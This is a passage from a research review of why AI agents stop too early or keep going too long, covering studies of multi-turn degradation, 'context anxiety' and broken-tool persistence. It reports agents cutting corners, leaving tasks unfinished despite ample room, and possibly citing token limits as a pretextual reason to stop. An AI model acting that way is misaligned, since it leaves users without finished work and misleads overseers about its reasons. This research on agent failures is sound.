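A bigger problem for the analogy is that reasoning removed the effect. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each reply, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The agents in the search study also reasoned before acting, so self-conditioning in this simple form probably doesn't explain their failures. One important difference is that the Qwen3 models could see their earlier answers but not their earlier reasoning, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers. A search agent's context usually includes its earlier reasoning, including its remarks about being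 stuck.

Asking for verification did not reliably fix the problem either. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

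### When failure leads to repetition or recovery

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). They acknowledge that deciding which steps in these tasks are correct is subjective.

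A record of failure can also keep an agent going in the wrong direction instead of making it quit. In the WebShop example, the agent got stuck in an endless loop of rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) similarly reports that agents running on small models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. About 83% of that effect came from having the text of the failed call in the context, where the model can copy it.

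A record of failed attempts may also help agents. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, from 76.0% when the new error was of the same type as the first, and from 47.5% when it was of a different type. Some errors may be easier to recover from than others, so the gap doesn't prove that the agents learned from the first error.

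A coding agent's failed edit may remain in a file as well as in the agent's context, and either could cause the next mistake. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that researchers demonstrated self-conditioning with invented histories and no environment in which an error could remain. The distinction matters less for search, because a failed query doesn't change the web.

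### Early answers that stay in the context

The record can also contain a premature answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting complete instructions into small pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. The first message asks only how long before he is ready for the snowball fight. A model that hasn't yet heard about the melting might answer three hours, and later have to replace that with the correct answer, five hours.

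The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. On average, the models scored 39% lower when they got the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it in full in one message. They kept 95.1% of their original performance when all the pieces were listed in a single message, so the rewording explains very little of the loss.

Models scored lower when they answered early in a conversation. On the coding and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Early answers left more room for further attempts, and Laban and colleagues counted the best one, which should have favored answering early. They suggest that early answers contain assumptions that later conflict with what the user says. Answers also got longer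 over the course of a conversation, which fits the idea that models built on old attempts instead of starting again. But the researchers didn't control when the models answered, so the timing result is only a correlation.

A better test added a final turn to the conversations. The user said that the earlier solutions were wrong, repeated every piece of the instruction in a list and asked for another attempt. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it. With the same information, it did about 14 points worse after several attempts than with a clean start.

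Context length is an unlikely explanation. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) report that every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens of context, and most needed fewer than 8,000. They also found that, like the prompt to continue searching, warning models in advance that the user might reveal the task gradually helped little, raising scores by only about 1%.

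Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether the models' own replies were to blame. They replayed finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged", then had the model write its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. In a smaller sample, the score rose by 0.069 with a short replacement and by 0.068 with one that had as many words as the original, so the benefit didn't come from having fewer words.

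The average change was small because large gains on some tasks offset large losses on others. Among tasks scored as right or wrong, the replacement turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give a different answer when it tries again. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required tool calls and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, where earlier replies probably contained useful work. The harm therefore seems to come from particular replies, and deleting every reply also removes the useful ones.

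For search agents, this suggests that an early wrong assumption can persist despite evidence against it. The agent in the Alaska episode, for example, kept assuming that the question was about the United States. The conversation experiments help explain why an agent's later searches may be less useful than its first ones. They don't show that such assumptions make agents stop, since the simulated user decided how long each conversation lasted.

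### What changed with newer models

Newer models still have this problem in conversations, but to a lesser degree. Laban and his team repeated their test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

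In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between coding and other work. They adapted tasks from Laban's benchmark and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models averaged 91.7% accuracy when they received the whole task in one message and 55.4% when they received it in instalments. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94.4% to 43.0% on database queries.

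Accuracy fell further even when the user's added messages left the requirements unchanged. It fell to 51.0% when the user added two messages that clarified a requirement, and to 47.4% when the user proposed a change and then rejected it. In the second case, the new errors often included the rejected proposal, as if it still applied. Search agents face a similar problem when they rule out a candidate, because it stays in the context.

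Training can greatly improve how models handle tasks given in instalments. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to hold back its answer while information is missing, then answer as it would have if it had received everything at once. The method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on these tasks.

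## The case that models misjudge how much room they have left

An agent can also stop early when nothing has gone wrong, because it predicts that it will run out of tokens before it finishes. On this view, the model's estimate of its remaining room matters more than the length of the context or the failures in it. This pattern of behaviour is informally called context anxiety, though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anxious.

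An agent is right to wrap up if it really is running out of room. Suppose it has 60,000 tokens left and needs 40,000 to finish and check its work. It should carry on, but it may stop if it overestimates the remaining work at 70,000 tokens or underestimates the remaining room at 30,000. A model could make either mistake without the other.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin

The best-known report comes from Cognition, which rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that the new model raised planning performance by 18% and scores on complete tasks by 12%. The model also behaved differently enough that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design. Cognition described the differences in a longer post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, and a Fortune article, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan,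 2025), covers the post's main findings.

As the model neared its context limit, it began to summarise its work unprompted and to make quicker decisions. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished although it still had ample room. Cognition wrote that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and is "very precise about these wrong estimates". With 60,000 tokens left, for instance, such a model might put the figure at 23,400. (Those numbers are invented.)

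To remedy this, Cognition switched on a beta mode with a one-million-token window but still capped Devin's use at 200,000 tokens. According to Nolan, this restored the model's normal behaviour and ended the shortcuts.

The remedy is the most informative part of the account because it changed little besides the context limit given to the model. According to Anthropic, its software gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the size of the available context window at the start of every request, then reports the tokens used and remaining after each tool call. A session that had used 150,000 tokens would presumably show 850,000 remaining in the larger mode and 50,000 in the ordinary one, even if the rest of the text was identical. If extra text or a record of failure fully explained the problem, changing that number shouldn't help.

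This is one company's observation of one model, and Nolan gives no success rates with and without the larger window. It is also odd that a model with the correct figure in its context would get it wrong. Cognition also saw the model verify its own work more than earlier models had, so it wasn't checking less overall.

In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported the same tendency in its own coding harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early as it approached what it took to be its limit. The tendency was so strong that summarising the earlier conversation did not solve the problem, and the engineers had to clear the context and start a fresh agent. This slightly complicates the explanation, because summarising frees up room, so a model that responded only to the remaining space should have gone back to normal. Perhaps the summary preserved some sign that the session had been long,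 but the post doesn't report a test of this.

### Six models and the Tower of Hanoi

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure context anxiety directly in *Lost in Context*. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs, a stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 4,095 for twelve. The puzzle is useful here because the method is the same at every size, so much of the added difficulty comes from the length of the answer.

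The researchers gave six models 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes between two and twelve disks, and required them to write every move on its own line. After some attempts were lost to technical errors, 1,585 were usable. Language-model judges then searched the reasoning traces for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write, such as "cannot list all moves in my response". Remarks that the puzzle was difficult did not count. The researchers classed a failed attempt as anxiety-driven if it contained a remark about length, and as a failure of capability if it did not.

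The six models differed enormously:

| Model | Share of failures classed as anxiety-driven | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that made the term popular, is near the bottom. The share is also a poor guide to how well a model performs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cited length in nearly three quarters of its failures, yet it solved more puzzles than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which almost never cited it. Some of the spread may reflect how models describe their failures rather than why they fail.

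To see whether anxious models misjudge the length of the task, the researchers compared an estimate with the real figure:

$$T = \frac{\text{tokens the model estimated}}{\text{tokens it actually used}}$$

When the trace contained a worried remark, models overestimated how many tokens their answer would take by about 24%, and when it didn't, they underestimated by about 19%. For a 1,000-token answer, those errors correspond to guesses of 1,240 and 810 tokens. Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that the overestimate leads a model to give up before making a real attempt.

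The measurement doesn't quite support that explanation, because the model made its estimate after it had answered. The researchers showed the model its finished answer and asked how many tokens it contained, excluding the reasoning. This tests how well a model counts the tokens in a text it can see, which may be a poor guide to what it expected before it started. The overestimate could even result from giving up, rather than cause it. A model that gives up might write the first few moves and then "continue the pattern". If it later estimates the length of the complete solution instead of the shortened one, its estimate will be too high.

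### Lower accuracy and longer answers

Larger puzzles produce more failures and more remarks about length, so a simple comparison of accuracy would mislead. The researchers adjusted for this with a regression:

$$Y_{idm} = \alpha + \beta C_{idm} + \mu_m + \gamma_d + \varepsilon_{idm}$$

Here $Y$ indicates whether model $m$ solved puzzle $i$ with $d$ disks, and $C$ indicates whether the trace contained a worried remark. The terms $\mu_m$ and $\gamma_d$ account for each model's average ability and each puzzle size's average difficulty, $\alpha$ is the baseline, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. The estimate of $\beta$ is −0.153 (standard error 0.026), so attempts with a worried remark were about 15 percentage points less likely to succeed than attempts without one, after adjusting for model and puzzle size.

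That adjustment wrongly assumes that the gap between any two models is the same at every puzzle size. All six models solved every two-disk puzzle, but with eight disks o4 Mini solved 61% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 22%. If a model talks about length mainly at the sizes where it starts to struggle, that difficulty will account for some of the 15 points. Worry about length also wasn't randomly assigned, so the regression can't show whether it caused failures or only accompanied them.

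Another result fits the theory less well. A model that cuts its work short to save room should write less, but correct solutions with a worried remark used 2,323 more tokens than those without one, an increase of 54%. Failed attempts with such a remark were also longer than those without. Igbinedion and colleagues think the worry also does harm by making the model's solutions longer and less efficient. A more mundane possibility is that a long trace offers more opportunities for a remark about length, and gives the model more reason to make one.

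In another task, models had to find the shortest path across a grid with obstacles, ranging from 5×5 to 12×12 squares. Worried traces again had lower accuracy, but this time the correct ones among them were shorter rather than longer.

### When the answer really doesn't fit

Some of the worried remarks were true. The researchers estimate that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, so the 4,095 moves for twelve disks would take roughly 102,000 tokens, but both Claude models were capped at 64,000 output tokens. The estimate must be rough, because the study also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of these puzzles. The other models need about 13 tokens per move, or 53,000 in total. That fits within their limits, but it leaves DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking fewer than 7,000 tokens for any reasoning that counts toward the same cap.

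This matters particularly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Based on its accuracy at each size, twelve-disk puzzles account for about 39% of its failures, so they could include all of the 10.7% that the study attributes to anxiety. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, they account for about 35%. Even if all of those failures were anxiety-driven, at least half of its anxiety-driven failures must have happened on puzzles whose answers would have fitted, so it did misjudge how much room it had.

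The classification is also somewhat noisy. Three people labelled 50 traces and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The panel of judge models agreed with their consensus about as well (0.42), missing 20% of the worried traces and wrongly marking 21% of the others as worried. Random errors would normally make the accuracy gap look smaller than it is, but errors that are more common in failed attempts could inflate it.

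### Training the worry away

The study's best evidence comes from an experiment in which Igbinedion and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on reasoning traces that solved the puzzle without any worried remarks. The traces came from several stronger models and from gpt-oss-20b itself, and the model learned only from the reasoning, not from the lists of moves. The researchers trained a control version the same way on correct traces of every kind, including those with worried remarks. For the main test, they trained only on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested only on puzzles with odd numbers. They also tested on the grid task, which was absent from the training data.

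| Test | Before training | Correct traces without worry | All correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7×7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

With 30 puzzles at each size, the rise from 76.7% to 83.3% at five disks is a difference of two puzzles, which could be luck. The gap between the two trained versions is eleven puzzles, which is much less likely to be luck. It suggests that training on examples of worried reasoning can substantially hurt performance even when the examples end in the right answer. But leaving out the worried traces may also have changed the mix in other ways, such as by favouring shorter traces or particular teacher models. On the 5×5 grid, most of the improvement also appeared in the control version, so leaving out the worried traces can't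 be the main cause.

Before training, gpt-oss-20b's traces showed worry about running out of space at a rate of 0.28 with five disks and 0.63 with seven, although those answers need only about 400 and 1,650 tokens. This worry is hard to explain except as a misjudgement of the room left, and it may be the study's clearest evidence that models make this mistake.

After training, the rates fell to 0.12 and 0.34. With seven disks, the model expressed worry in roughly nine fewer of 30 traces but solved only one more puzzle. It wrote traces of up to 38,000 tokens and still got the answer wrong. In most of these cases, the model seems to have been unable to solve the puzzle even without the worry, so a user would gain little from the extra persistence.

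### From a puzzle to an agent

A Tower of Hanoi attempt is a single reply to a short prompt, with no accumulated history of searches or tool results. The limit is the length of that reply, whereas Devin's was the space left in a long session. The experiment shows that models can misjudge length with an almost empty context. It didn't vary how full the context was, so it doesn't show whether a fuller context makes the misjudgement worse.

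How much room a model expects to have left also explains little of the evidence for the other views. A few hundred extra tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on easy mathematics problems, though they can hardly have left it short of space. The search agents that gave up on BrowseComp also had plenty of room, and the one that failed to name Bobby Womack wrote that it had run out of search options, not tokens. An agent's stated reason may not be the true cause, however, and a model that cites its token limit may also just be giving an acceptable-sounding reason to stop.

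### Forecasting the cost of a task

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents generally underestimate the resources their tasks will need, the opposite of what we would expect if context anxiety were the usual error. It tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, search questions, software bugs and the management of a simulated warehouse.

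The researchers first recorded each agent doing the task without a budget. Then they replayed the record up to each step, added a summary of what the agent had used so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. Because the researchers asked afterwards, forecasting did not add to the agent's usage on the task. Unlike the Hanoi estimates, these were true forecasts, since the model saw only the steps up to that point.

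In all 20 combinations of model and task, the forecasts were too low more often than too high. Weaker models tended to be more optimistic. The ranges were also poor. Even the best, Gemini's on the warehouse task, contained the true figure in only 50.2% of successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7's ranges on the search questions contained it in 23.1% of successful runs, although the model answered more of those questions correctly than any other. In general, skill at a task was only weakly related to skill at forecasting it (a correlation of about 0.35).

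Agents were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that would fail, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they typically predicted failure only in the last fifth. On the search questions, three of the five models scored zero at detecting runs that would fail, though most of those runs lasted only a few turns, which gave the agents little chance to notice.

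These results count against the idea that agents generally overestimate what they need. They conflict less with the Hanoi study than they seem to, because models that made no worried remarks also underestimated what they needed there. Models may usually be too optimistic, with context anxiety confined to some models and situations. The budgets were also small, at 2,500 tokens for Sokoban and 3,500 for search, far from the point where Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to hurry. Lin and colleagues also told the agents how much they had used, so the study didn't test Cognition's claim that a model can misjudge how much it has left.

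A rule that ended a run as soon as the agent declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because agents sometimes gave up on tasks they would have solved. Those lost successes are cases of premature commitment, but the saving could still be worth it where tokens are expensive and failures do little harm.

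Training taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether a task would succeed within its budget, but not to estimate reliably how much of the budget the task would need. Its accuracy at predicting success rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, the ranges it predicted for the amount needed contained the true amount at most 47% of the time.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's newer models seem to show much less of this behaviour. Anthropic's March 2026 post says Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" it, which let the engineers run the agent in one continuous session. A later Anthropic post, *Scaling Managed Agents*, says that with the same harness the behaviour "was gone" and clearing the context had become "dead weight". Neither post gives a failure rate, so the two descriptions may differ only in wording.

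The behavior hasn't vanished entirely. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes rare cases in which that model, deep into a very long session, suggests starting a new one, offers to hand the work over or cuts back the work it had planned. This happens mostly when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. As in Devin, the remedy is to change what the model is told about its remaining context. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown where they can, and otherwise to tell the model that it has ample context and should continue.

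Anthropic has moved away from automatic countdowns. According to its *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 track their remaining context window this way, and Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms. Developers can still set an explicit budget for newer models. *Prompting best practices* also warns that Claude may try to finish up as it nears the limit unless the prompt explains that the harness will shorten the context and let it continue.

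The newest models can still end their work too soon for other reasons. The same reference lists "finishing long tasks" as a point that needs attention with Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and early stopping in long agent prompts as one with Claude Haiku 5.5. It covers both separately from its advice on context limits. Claude Fable 5 occasionally announces its next action and then ends its turn without taking it, and Anthropic reports that "continue" is enough to restart it. The search agents that gave up on BrowseComp barely improved when researchers tried something similar, so the two kinds of stopping probably have different causes.

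Cognition's account of its older models has also shifted away from token limits. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a promotional interview, Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, describes leaving Claude Fable 5 to work in Devin for eight hours overnight. He says that earlier models, when they investigated a fault, would "confidently claim the first plausible thing they discover and then stop". He says developers had trained those models to give an answer no matter what, and doesn't mention the context window as a cause.

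## The case that agents more often go on too long

The first three views try to explain why agents stop too soon. According to the fourth, agents more often keep going after their own reading of the evidence should have made them stop, and accumulating useless results does little to change this.

The main evidence comes from Zhang, Wan and colleagues' *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026). They deliberately broke an agent's search tool, then recorded whether the agent noticed and whether it stopped using the tool.

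### A search tool that fails on purpose

Each question had its own collection of ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and answering it required facts from two of them. The agents could search, look up a keyword or finish with an answer, and had eight actions in total, including the answer. When the tool was broken, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection, which was almost always useless.

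Zhang and colleagues ran every question under six conditions: the tool worked throughout; failed throughout; failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered; or worked for two results and then failed. An agent would do badly in some conditions if it quit at the first bad result, and in others if it never quit.

To learn how an agent judged a result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the copy whether the result was "useful" or "useless", and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the agent's next step. With three small models, they used further copies to ask for beliefs, meaning the model's estimated chance of being right if it continued and if it answered at once. They could then compare these judgments and beliefs with what the agent did.

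They tested seven agents: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a 7B model trained to search.

### Accurate judgments, little stopping

The agents easily recognized that the tool was broken. Where the researchers recorded judgments, the agents called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most also recognized useful results. When they first retrieved a paragraph containing a needed fact, four of the models called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. Search-R1 called 89% of real results useless too, so its judgments carry little information.

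Yet after five "useless" judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114, or 40%. In one episode, it called every result irrelevant. At the sixth step it recalled that someone named Barlow was in a band, but it kept searching until it ran out of actions. It got the question right when forced to answer.

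For the three smallest models, answering after the fifth useless result was right 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing led to a right answer at most 7% of the time and used about 2.5 more tool calls. Going on was clearly a mistake under the study's scoring, which gives nothing for a wrong answer or for no answer. If a wrong answer instead loses $L$ points, answering with probability $p$ of being right beats abstaining only when

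$$L < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

That limit is about 0.67 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 0.2 for the small models. With a penalty of 1, the best response would have been to stop and report that the search tool wasn't working.

The agents' beliefs don't explain why they continued. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering at once. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

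The agents may instead have kept searching because they didn't know the rules. The basic prompt didn't include the eight-action limit or the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and an agent has little reason to stop when searches seem unlimited and carry no apparent penalty.

### Comparing agents at the same step

An agent that stops late may have responded to the useless results, or it may stop at a certain step regardless of the results. When a tool fails from the start, useless results and steps increase together, so the timing alone can't distinguish these explanations.

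Zhang and colleagues therefore compared different histories at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results. In one history it judged all five useless, and in another it judged only the second one useful. An agent that responds to a run of failures should answer more often in the first history, while one that decides only by the number of steps taken should answer equally often in both.

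Let $p_t^a$ be the share of agents that answer after $t$ results when all were useless, and $p_t^b$ the share when the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful. The researchers averaged the difference over three to six results:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(p_t^a - p_t^b)}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{n_t^a\, n_t^b}{n_t^a + n_t^b},$$

where $n_t^a$ and $n_t^b$ are the numbers of cases. In simulations, an agent that always answers at its sixth action scores 0, and one that answers after five useless judgments in a row scores +0.38. A cruder measure, which compares answering after four or five failures with answering after one or two, gave these simulated agents +0.50 and +0.44, and so couldn't tell them apart.

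The four general-purpose open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative score can be sensible, since an agent that has found something useful has more reason to answer. The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of finding something useful from the effect of repeated failures. For the three smallest models, each additional useless judgment lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so the run of failures wasn't pushing them to stop.

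The result held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. It weakened somewhat when the failed results were on the right topic but lacked the needed facts, which is closer to how real searches fail. In that case, the open models answered 5% to 21% of questions after five useless judgments.

### Telling the agent more

If agents persist because they lack some piece of information, supplying it should help. Zhang and colleagues tried several versions of this.

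Telling agents that they could answer from memory barely affected Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B had been going on too long, and this permission made it stop sooner, but at the wrong times. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model committed too early on 55% of questions, answering before it had seen a single real result.

Stating the limit, with a countdown of remaining actions, made the small models answer, but mostly on their last action. Doubling the limit to 16 moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many calls to the broken tool without getting more questions right. Qwen3-32B did better, answering around the sixth action under the shorter limit and the seventh under the longer one, though when it stopped still didn't depend on the useless results.

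When the prompt stated the rule "answer after five useless results in a row", Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed it. The other two models tested often answered early, regardless of how they had judged the results. The three smallest models failed to base their stopping on the evidence even when the prompt showed them a running count of their useless judgments, so losing count doesn't fully explain the failure.

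When each search deducted 0.05 points from the score, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question, whatever the evidence. Its average success over the six conditions rose from 51.8% to 66.3%, the highest under any instruction or rule tested on it. Some of that gain may come from a fix for formatting errors that was missing from the earlier runs. Still, an agent can score well without using the evidence to decide when to stop, at least when wrong answers aren't penalized.

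### A rule the harness enforces

The most reliable way to make stopping follow the evidence was to take the decision away from the model. After five useless judgments in a row, the harness removed the search and lookup actions and left only the option to answer. These are the shares of questions each agent got right:

| Agent | Broken tool, alone | Broken tool, with rule | All six conditions, alone | All six conditions, with rule |
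|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.3% | 10.0% | 19.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 14.3% | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 15.3% | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7% | 26.7% | 50.9% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 38.0% | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Claude Sonnet 5, tested on only 100 questions, is the partial exception. With a broken tool and without the rule's help, it answered 69 of them, and it stopped more often at a given step when the tool had failed from the start than when it had failed from the third result. But on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule stepped in, the model had run out of actions when working without the rule. The rule's benefit across all six conditions was too small to distinguish from chance.

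Some of the benefit came from stopping at all, not from choosing the right moment. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's judgments in the rule with random ones, keeping the share of "useless" judgments the same, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 19.2% to 22.6%, most of the gain it made with its own judgments. Qwen3-8B kept only about a fifth of its gain. A simple test of whether a result shared words with the question worked about as well as the models' judgments.

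A fixed rule can also make agents stop too early. When the tool recovered after exactly five failures, the rule made agents answer just before the search would have started working. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0% to 19.7%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 42.7% to 29.0%. The threshold of five suited sources that recovered after at most three failures, so a developer whose tools fail differently would have to choose a different one.

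### Searching past the answer

Agents can search too long even when their search tool works. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) tested Search-R1 on 200 questions, with up to four searches each. Before each search, Luo asked a separate copy of the agent to answer from the text retrieved so far. The copy already had the right answer before 143 of the 523 searches (27.3%). On 60 questions the extra searching was only wasted effort, but on 10 the agent ended with a wrong answer it could have avoided by stopping.

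These figures depend on hindsight, because Luo knew the right answers and the agent didn't. Searching also helped on average. The copy was right on 18.5% of questions with no search, 34.0% after at most one and 47.0% after at most four. Luo then trained a small model to decide when the evidence was sufficient and tested it on 800 other questions. The small model saved only 3.7% of searches, and 27 of its 69 early stops came when the copy didn't yet have the right answer.

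Whether an agent searches too much also depends on what counts as enough. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of documentation written by agents, cites a study called SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of episodes. Luo counts a search as sufficient once the agent could name the right answer, whereas SeekBench requires evidence to support the answer. An agent that guesses correctly after one search would therefore meet Luo's standard but not SeekBench's.

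### Loops and message limits

In tests of web agents with long histories, running out of steps is much more common than ending too early. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, had agents complete half of a task on a live website. They then filled the history with unrelated tasks, up to a total of 25,000 to 150,000 tokens, and asked for the other half. GPT-4.1's success fell from 44.4% without the filler to 2.7% with the longest history, and o4-mini's from 46.2% to 21.2%. Over all lengths, the attempts ended as follows:

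| Model | Succeeded | Ended the task unfinished | Ran out of steps in a loop | Ran out of steps otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 6.9% | 44.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 4 | 27.0% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 40.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 2.7% | 43.2% | 19.4% |

With every model, agents ran out of steps at least three times as often as they ended the task unfinished, and with o4-mini they did so 23 times as often. An agent in a loop usually repeated the same useless action until it reached the step limit, even with instructions to recognise loops and try something else. Agents that ran out of steps without looping had often gone to the wrong site.

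This is direct evidence against the view that extra text alone makes agents stop early. The histories were long and the filler was irrelevant, but the mix of errors showed no clear trend with length. However, the models are from 2025, and the agents' main difficulty was often remembering the task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a survey of agent failures, describes similar behaviour in coding agents, which reread files and repeat failed calls as conversations grow.

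But reaching a limit doesn't always mean an agent should have stopped sooner. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), four open models answered clinical questions by searching the medical literature. When they could find the published review that settled the question, 11 of 780 runs reached the limit of 40 messages. When Gumus hid the review, 43 of 160 runs reached it, and none of those 43 produced an answer.

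*AgentSwing* (2026) offers a useful way to read such results. It splits an agent's success rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = \eta\,\rho,$$

where $\eta$ is the chance of reaching an answer within the limit and $\rho$ is the chance that this answer is right. Gumus graded answers on a scale from 0 to 1, but the same arithmetic works. The model muse-glimmer finished 27 of 40 runs and averaged 0.640 on those, for an overall score of 0.432. Nemotron-3.5-super's finished answers were slightly worse, at 0.584, but it finished 39 runs and scored 0.570 overall.

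Gumus then doubled the 40-message limit on the 24 questions that agents had the most trouble finishing, for the three models that had most often run out. Scores rose by 0.295 for muse-glimmer, 0.286 for ornith-1.5 and 0.072 for qwen3.8, though the last gain is uncertain. Of these models' 42 runs that the old limit had cut off, 20 finished on a new attempt with more than 40 messages, 15 finished within 40 and 7 ran out again. Many of the agents therefore hadn't gone on too long, and needed only more messages or a luckier attempt.

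### Evidence from longer tasks

If current agents usually stopped too soon, they should struggle with long tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. METR found in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, as Albayaydh and colleagues recount. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update on public models, reports rapid improvement in the skills that AI research requires.

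Models that habitually quit early could hardly keep completing longer and longer tasks, so early stopping can't be a general barrier to long work. This trend is weaker evidence that agents go on too long, because a time horizon doesn't show how the failed attempts ended. It also measures how long tasks take humans, and the agent may take far less time. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks require software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity skills and, unlike most real work, are self-contained and well specified. A coding agent can often run a test to find out whether it has finished, but an agent searching the web for an obscure person has no such signal.

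### How both faults can be real

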